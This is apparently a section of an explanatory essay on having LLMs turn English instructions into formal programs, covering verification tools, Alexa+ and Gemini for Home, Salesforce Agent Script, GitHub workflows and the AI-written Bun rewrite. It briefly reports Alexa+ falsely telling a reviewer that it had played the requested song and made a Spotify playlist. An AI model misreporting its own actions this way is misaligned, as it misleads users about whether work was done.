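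In theory, the method is safe even if all the candidates are bad. If every candidate reminder query used `issued_on`, none would be sufficient for an owner who counts from the due date. The search would ask about the strictest one first, reject it and report that it found no safe formula. But the current software skips that first question and assumes the strictest candidates are safe. In a larger study of 152 rules, 10 had no safe candidate, and Acar and Goldweber found those cases only by checking flagged results by hand.

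The method gives a rule one exact meaning and describes precisely what remains open, which makes the translation easier to check. It keeps the translation faithful in only one direction, and only to the extent that the LLM is right about what it accepts.

### Letting the user confirm the meaning

In all the systems above, a model decides which formula fits the English, apart from the few questions that Monty passes on. Astrogator's designers want the user to decide. The user reads a formal query that resembles English, and software then checks whether LLM-written code does what the query requires. The code is in Ansible, a language with which one computer, the controller, sets up others. This is one of the queries:

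```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word `remote` specifies that the file being copied is already on the remote computer, a detail that English usually leaves out. The designers asked six LLMs for code to copy a file from one place to another on the same remote computer, but their request didn't say which computer the file was on. All six wrote code that copied the file from the controller instead.

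The query language also hides details that users can't be expected to know. A user who wants the Python library numpy writes `numpy`, and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the package name `python3-numpy` on the Debian operating system. Astrogator checks a program by working out how the program would change files, users and installed software, then comparing these changes with the ones the query requires.

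The six LLMs wrote 1,260 programs for the 21 tasks, and tests showed that 334 were correct:

| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| Incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Of the programs Astrogator accepted, 80% were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs. Current models would write far fewer incorrect programs. If 95% of a model's programs were correct and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of the accepted programs would be correct, although a better model's mistakes might be harder to catch.

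Many of the correct programs that Astrogator rejected used an alternative the knowledge base didn't list, such as `LC_ALL="C"` instead of `LC_ALL=C`. Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 61 would work under some extra assumption, for example that a certain user account already exists. Astrogator lists these assumptions so that the user can reject them, but in the test it accepted the programs without user review.

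Seven other programs are more worrying. Some tasks had a condition, such as creating a file only if it doesn't exist yet. Four of the seven programs overwrote the file every time, and Astrogator accepted them because its rules allow a program to do more than the query asks. Most people who read "if the file doesn't exist, create it" would assume that an existing file would not be overwritten. As with Attempto Controlled English, a formal query's resemblance to English can mislead readers about what it means.

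The 83% and 92% rates cover only the step from the formal query to the code. The designers wrote all 21 queries by hand, and no users tried to confirm them. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, the designers expect that LLMs could write the queries but leave that step for later work. Astrogator provides a single meaning and good checkability, but nobody has measured whether ordinary users would notice a query that doesn't match what they want.

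### Policies that still need a model when they run

Some instructions contain words that can't be defined in terms of database columns. Suppose the owner wants the billing chatbot to pass a conversation to a person once a customer has made the same unresolved complaint three times. Software can count exactly, but deciding whether two messages make the same complaint requires some understanding of language.

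Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, handle such policies by turning them into Python programs that ask a small model narrow questions. For the complaint rule, a program could look like this:

```python
def needs_a_person(messages):
    for i, first in enumerate(messages):
        repeats = [m for m in messages[i+1:] if same_complaint(first, m)]
        if len(repeats) >= 2:
            return True
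    return False
```

Only `same_complaint` calls the model, with a question that has two possible answers, and Python code handles everything else. Salesforce's Agent Script similarly divides work between fixed rules and a model.

SCOPE starts with a program that contains the whole policy as a single question. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then splits that question into smaller ones and writes new test cases on which the program is likely to disagree with the policy. Separate runs of the same model label these cases, and SCOPE revises the program over up to eight rounds. After that, the program needs only the small model. Removing the new test cases lowered accuracy on three of the study's four tasks.

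The table compares models that read the whole policy with models that ran SCOPE's programs. The last row measures overlap with the correct answer, because a request can refer to several panels:

| Task | gpt-5.4-nano, whole policy | gpt-5.4-nano, SCOPE program | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SCOPE program | gpt-5.5 with reasoning, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing an automated critic of coaching messages | 60% | 85% | 78% | 94% |
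| Passing on repeated complaints | 56% | 82% | 91% | 89% |
| Checking an AI agent's research plan | 59% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Finding which dashboard panels a user means | 38% | 78% | 89% | 82% |

The programs helped the weakest model most. With a better small model, they performed nearly as well as gpt-5.5 on average and cost much less.

SCOPE's programs also gave more repeatable answers. Mazza and Levi ran the dashboard task five times. Two small models with SCOPE's programs changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of the examples, compared with 37% for the reasoning model gpt-5.5 and 26% for the reasoning model gemini-3.1-pro. However, this was only one task, and some of the stability may come from the small models answering without written reasoning rather than from splitting up the policy.

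A SCOPE program is easier to check than a model's decision on the whole policy, since anyone can see which narrow answers led to the result. But it has no formal guarantee. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that its correctness depends on the stronger model's interpretation of the policy. The meaning of `same_complaint` also still depends on the small model's interpretation.

### The step that no software can verify

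In all these systems, a model or a person still has to decide whether a piece of English matches a piece of formal language, and no software can verify that decision. Acar and Goldweber accept this limitation, writing that "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence". Astrogator's designers explain why. They define a correct program as one that the user would accept, and only the user knows which programs those are.

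The objection is right, but it applies just as much to a hand-written grammar. Somebody had to decide that "with" means `BilledTo` and that "older" refers to the date of issue. A programmer who writes the query by hand makes the same decisions. The objection is no reason to prefer a traditional parser, but it is a good reason to ask what a "verified" program has been verified against.

The amount a model has to judge at once also matters. Acar and Goldweber's LLM made more unsafe choices when it judged whole formulas instead of the differences between them, and GPT-4 judged parses better when Coppola directed it to one phrase. Both experiments were small, but they suggest that dividing the unverified step into narrow questions can make it more reliable.

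The step also needs to happen only once if it produces a formal program. An accountant can review the reminder query on the first day and permanently correct any mistake. If an LLM is the interpreter, reviewing Monday's emails does not guarantee that Tuesday's will be correct.

None of this removes mistakes that the writer and the checker share. In Acar and Goldweber's main study, Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and judged the candidate formulas, and in the larger study it also picked out suspicious results for people to inspect. If it always took "older" to refer to the date of issue, it could make the same mistake at every stage.

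A user who knows the business is the best protection against that, but there is little evidence from real users. Monty was tested with a program that knew the answer in place of a user, and Astrogator was tested without users. The closest evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues' experiments with PICK, in which people did better when they judged examples, but many still ended up with the wrong result.

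## What deployed products show

Language models now run in products whose users phrase requests however they like and can miss an alarm or lose a refund when the product fails. No benchmark reproduces these conditions, but it is hard to isolate the effect of the language software in a product. When Amazon rebuilt its voice assistant Alexa, it changed the language software, voices, screens and connected services at about the same time, with no control group that got the other changes but kept the old language software. Reports about products can also be biased, because companies want to sell them and customers are more likely to write about a light that stayed off than one that came on. A product's record is therefore good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but weak evidence of how often.

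### Voice assistants

Voice assistants come closest to a straight swap of a parser for an LLM. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, calls the older ones "template matchers" in Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), a repost of an article that Jennifer Pattison Tuohy wrote for The Verge. The software looks for a keyword such as "play" and then expects one to three more words. A template for lights might look like this:

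```
turn  ( on | off )  [name of a device]
```

This is a very small controlled natural language. Users had to learn the exact device names, but Tuohy found that the old assistants generally turned on the lights reliably for those who did. If a request fitted no template, Alexa replied that it wasn't sure how to help. Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser similarly gave few wrong answers and many refusals.

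Amazon began rolling out an LLM-based version of Alexa, called Alexa+, in March 2025, and Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home. To switch on a lamp, the LLM has to write a call to an API, the set of commands that a device accepts from other software. Amazon has grouped these APIs with instructions and other software into "experts", each for one type of task. The LLM therefore translates requests into formal commands, which the devices still use. But unlike a saved reminder query, each spoken command needs a new translation, even if the user has given the same command hundreds of times.

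The new assistants accept a wider range of English. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), the reviewer says "turn on the light over the sink" without knowing the lamp's official name, and "it's really damp in the bathroom" starts the exhaust fan. Alexa+ also understood the reviewer's five-year-old son, whose pauses and repeated words had regularly confused the old version. Tuohy adjusted both the lights and the heating by saying "I want it dimmer in here and warmer". Kevin Roose of The New York Times set three kitchen timers in one sentence, according to his review, which Molla quotes in *Amazon and Apple are struggling with their AI voice assistants*.

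Simple commands got less reliable. When Roose asked Alexa+ to cancel an alarm, which the old Alexa had done hundreds of times, nothing happened. Alexa+ often failed to run Tuohy's usual coffee machine routine and gave a different explanation almost every time. Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* describes Gemini for Home as slower than its predecessor and sometimes worse at the task. Siegler read perhaps a dozen reviews of Alexa+ and noticed that they called it an upgrade while mostly describing a downgrade.

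These reports come from a few households, but Dhruv Jain, who studies such systems at the University of Michigan, told Tuohy that the newer assistants had also been less reliable in research. Amazon and Google have both acknowledged the problem.

Riedl suggests two causes: LLMs choose their words partly at random, and an API call needs exactly the right syntax. Servers that produce repeatable output can address the first and constrained decoding the second, but neither ensures that the call names the right lamp.

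Alexa+ can also translate a request once and store the result. The Consumer Reports reviewer asked it to turn on the backyard lights whenever a camera detected motion in the middle of the night. Alexa+ created a routine, a stored if-then rule, that applies from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The request didn't give exact hours, but the user can see which ones Alexa+ chose. Tuohy found creating routines by voice far easier than using the app, though the routines ran less reliably than before.

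### Misunderstandings and broken connections

In mid-2026 the technology reviewer David Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks and reported in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* that the assistant got about half right. Many of the tasks came from Amazon's own list of things to try, so the test leaned toward new features. Amazon replied that most customers have a better experience and that it was fixing several of the bugs.

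A wrong result doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the sentence. The table combines some of Pogue's failures with one from Consumer Reports and one from mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), by a German reviewer who gave up on Alexa+ after a week:

| Request | What Alexa+ did | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Set a lamp to a certain brightness | Tried to turn up the heating | Misread the request |
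| Order through Grubhub | Kept asking whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats | Lost track of the conversation |
| Send a plumber "ASAP" | Replied "I'm Alexa, not Shaq" | Misheard the word |
| Play "Take Five" | Played other jazz pieces, then nothing | Wrong Spotify account details |
| Change the temperature | Could read the thermostat but not adjust it | Faulty device connection |
| Open the kitchen curtain | Did not recognize the curtain for weeks | Faulty device list |

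A perfect parser would have failed on the last three as well. Pogue spent hours tracing the music problem to Spotify. Alexa+ had the account registered as free, which can't play particular songs on request, and entering the login again fixed it. Since Pogue doesn't count the failures by cause, the score of about half doesn't measure how well Alexa+ understands English.

Calendar requests support the same conclusion. Alexa+ moved Pogue's board meeting from Tuesday to Friday at 3 p.m. without trouble, and it set up an event for the first and third Tuesdays of every month for Consumer Reports. Those requests are at least as hard to interpret as one about a lamp. The quality of the connection to each service probably explains much of the difference in results.

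But the LLM made the connection faults harder to diagnose. Alexa+ said it had found the real "Take Five" while the wrong tune was playing. It can make playlists only in Amazon's own music service, but when Pogue asked for one of Broadway opening numbers, it said it had made one on Spotify. The German reviewer missed how the old Alexa would simply say it couldn't help. A billing system with the same fault would report that all the reminders had gone out when the mail program had rejected half of them. The owner should check the mail program's log rather than rely on the model's reply.

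### Repairs during 2026

Google spent the autumn of 2026 fixing Gemini for Home. The updates changed several layers at once, so their effects are hard to separate. *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* (Oberoi, 2026) lists better hearing alongside fixes for light switches and cameras. Two weeks later, Google improved the handling of voice commands and made local control of some lights faster, according to *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026).

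The change most relevant to ambiguity came in November, when Gemini for Home became able to ask which device the user means if several match a request, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*. This works well in homes because the software has a list of the devices and can detect that two lamps fit the description. The owner's billing system has no comparable list of the possible meanings of "older than 30 days".

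Later that month, Google finished speeding up common commands and fixed a fault that sometimes made Gemini forget the conversation. Because of this fault, a user who had just turned off the living room lights could ask for them back on and get no result. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, adds that some users were starting to like the assistant more, mainly because it responded faster. These accounts rely largely on Google's release notes, which list repairs but not error rates. They are decent evidence that the assistant improved, but also that some very basic commands were still failing in late 2026. Google will retire Google Assistant from smart-home devices in August 2027, so people who prefer the old behavior will not be able to keep it.

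The evidence on Alexa+ is less clear. Wilmot's *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (2026) covers a July 2026 update that was supposed to make homes easier to control. The German reviewer's lamp trouble dates from November, but that was one household in an early-access program.

One option is to keep the template matcher for exact commands and send everything else to the LLM. Amazon combined fixed rules with an LLM in 2025, and its executives admitted to having "edges to sand", according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri*. Apple reportedly tried to join Siri's fixed rules to a generative model, then scrapped the attempt and started over. Part of the difficulty may be deciding which system gets each request. "Turn on the light over the sink" begins like a template command and ends like a description, so the software has to interpret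 the sentence before it can decide where to send it.

### Customer service: prose first, then a script

Salesforce, which sells business software, took a similar path with Agentforce, its product for building customer service agents. At first, customers configured an agent mostly in prose. For each message, an LLM chose the topic that best matched the user's intent, then chose actions, such as looking up an order, until it could reply. Customers could filter the topics and actions, but they could not require one action to follow another. They tried to get the same effect by filling their instructions with words like "always" and "only".

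Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* puts the success rate of such instructions at 95% and calls a 5% failure rate unacceptable for something like order returns. The announcement describes no study behind the figure: no model, no number of trials, and no definition of a failure. The definition makes a large difference. If 5% of conversations go wrong, a shop mishandles 50 returns in 1,000. If the agent breaks each instruction 5% of the time, independently, and a return involves five instructions, then

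```
1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23
```

and the shop mishandles about 230.

The announcement also introduces a remedy, a language called Agent Script, so Salesforce had a reason to make the problem sound serious, but it was also criticizing how its own product had worked until then. The 95% figure is not much use as a measurement. The general complaint is still believable, because models in controlled tests often break a rule when they have many to follow.

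Agent Script lets a customer fix some steps and leave others to the model. For the owner's billing chatbot, the division could look like this, in a simplified notation:

```
run  look_up_account
if   account has a disputed invoice:   go to topic "Disputes"
otherwise, tell the model:
     "Answer the customer's questions about their invoices politely."
```

Software executes the first two lines the same way every time, before the LLM runs. The last line is still English, which the LLM interprets during the conversation. Salesforce gives business hours as another example of a condition to check in advance.

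Customers can still write the program in English, but a formal language, Agent Script, now specifies the steps that must not vary. If they type "Always run account lookup immediately", the editor offers to convert the sentence into Agent Script, and they can switch between the two versions and edit either. Customers can check the conversion by reading the script, but Salesforce doesn't report how often the conversion is right or how many customers read the script.

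A second article, Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine*, compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable. One internal agent was supposed to quiz salespeople on new products but drifted into minor technical details from long documents. Salesforce reports that the agent worked well after the company added controls.

The same article contains an example that counts against strict rules. A Salesforce service agent with a broad instruction to be helpful began recommending competitors' software, so the company added the rule "Never mention another company's product". That rule is about as clear as an English instruction can be and is easy for a program to check, but it made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce says a looser instruction worked, which told the agent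 to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Nobody could write a test for that instruction that settles every case. Translating the strict rule into Agent Script would only have made the agent fail more consistently, because the rule itself was wrong.

### Workflows written in prose

GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code, goes further toward using the LLM as an interpreter. A GitHub Agentic Workflow is a text file with a formal header and instructions in ordinary English. This one asks for missing details when somebody reports a bug:

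```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
---
Read the new bug report. If it doesn't explain how to
reproduce the bug, politely ask for the missing steps.
```

The header determines when the workflow runs, what the model may read, and what it may do. In this example, the only permitted action is adding a comment. The model runs without permission to change anything, so it produces a request for a comment, and separate software checks the request against the header before posting the comment. The English below the header never becomes a program, so the model has to decide again on each run whether a report explains enough.

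People use these workflows for jobs such as sorting bug reports, investigating failed tests, updating documentation and writing status reports. Slight variation in comments between runs does no harm here, and a person can reject a proposed code change before it takes effect. GitHub advises keeping build and release steps, which must give the same result every time, in conventional workflows.

Syme defends natural-language programming for loose tasks like these. The design doesn't rely on the model to respect its limits, so if the model misreads the instruction, the worst result is an unhelpful comment. The reminder job would need broader permission to email customers, and a header of this kind can't block mistaken reminders while allowing justified ones.

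### A million lines with a program to compare against

AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so LLMs evidently produce formal language that works at a large scale. In August 2026 Paul Dix, a founder of the database company InfluxData, discussed Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In his essay *The end of programming*, he called it "absolutely mind blowing" that AI had written a million lines of code for the project and refined them into reliable software on millions of developers' machines (quoted in Willison, 2026).

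In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and suffered from crashes and memory leaks that Rust helps to prevent. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude translated all 1,448. Two other copies reviewed each translation. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to look for errors. In further rounds, copies fixed the errors the Rust compiler reported, then the failures in Bun's own tests. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

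The rewrite took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. On one operating system, the new version passed all 60,624 tests in the test suite, which contained nearly 1.4 million checks, with no tests skipped or deleted. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed".

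English played a limited part in this. Sumner used it to direct the work, for example to forbid Git commands that had caused copies of Claude to overwrite one another's changes. The Zig code already defined what Bun should do, so nobody described that in English, and tests written in a third language could check that the new version did the same. The project is a less impressive demonstration of natural-language programming than the million lines suggest, because most of the translation was from one formal language to another.

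*Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that even a complete success would be a narrower achievement than building a large new system, because the old code already existed. Dix anticipates this objection and thinks it undersells the result. Dix thinks AI can produce highly complex software whenever people can build a system to verify it and give proper direction. That is plausible, but for new software, building the verification system includes deciding what the program should do. An owner with an old billing program could ask for a new one that sends the same reminders, but an owner with only the reminder instruction has nothing to compare the new program with.

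Even with so much to check against, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means different things. In simplified form, one of them was:

```
Zig:    assert( add_file(f) == expected )
Rust:   debug_assert!( add_file(f) == expected )
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always runs the call inside the brackets. Rust removes the whole second line, including the part that adds the file, from the version that users receive. This broke a feature that reloads web pages during development for some projects, although the version that programmers use for testing worked.

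In another case, the translation contained a temporary value of 64 where the original had used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Formal languages did not prevent these mistakes, although each line had one defined meaning, but they made it possible to find the exact line at fault and fix it permanently. Bun's new version also fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one.

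### New work from a client's brief

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of what happens without an existing program to copy. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects, many of them outside programming, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

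No grammar-based parser could attempt these projects, because a client's brief leaves open far more details than any grammar resolves, and most of the work consists of settling them sensibly. People judge the finished work instead of comparing it with a reference formula, so the index measures something close to faithfulness. It can't show how much of the remaining failure is due to language, because an agent that delivers a poor animation may have misread the brief, or may have understood it and lacked the skill. The best agent falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, so a client has to inspect the work before using it.
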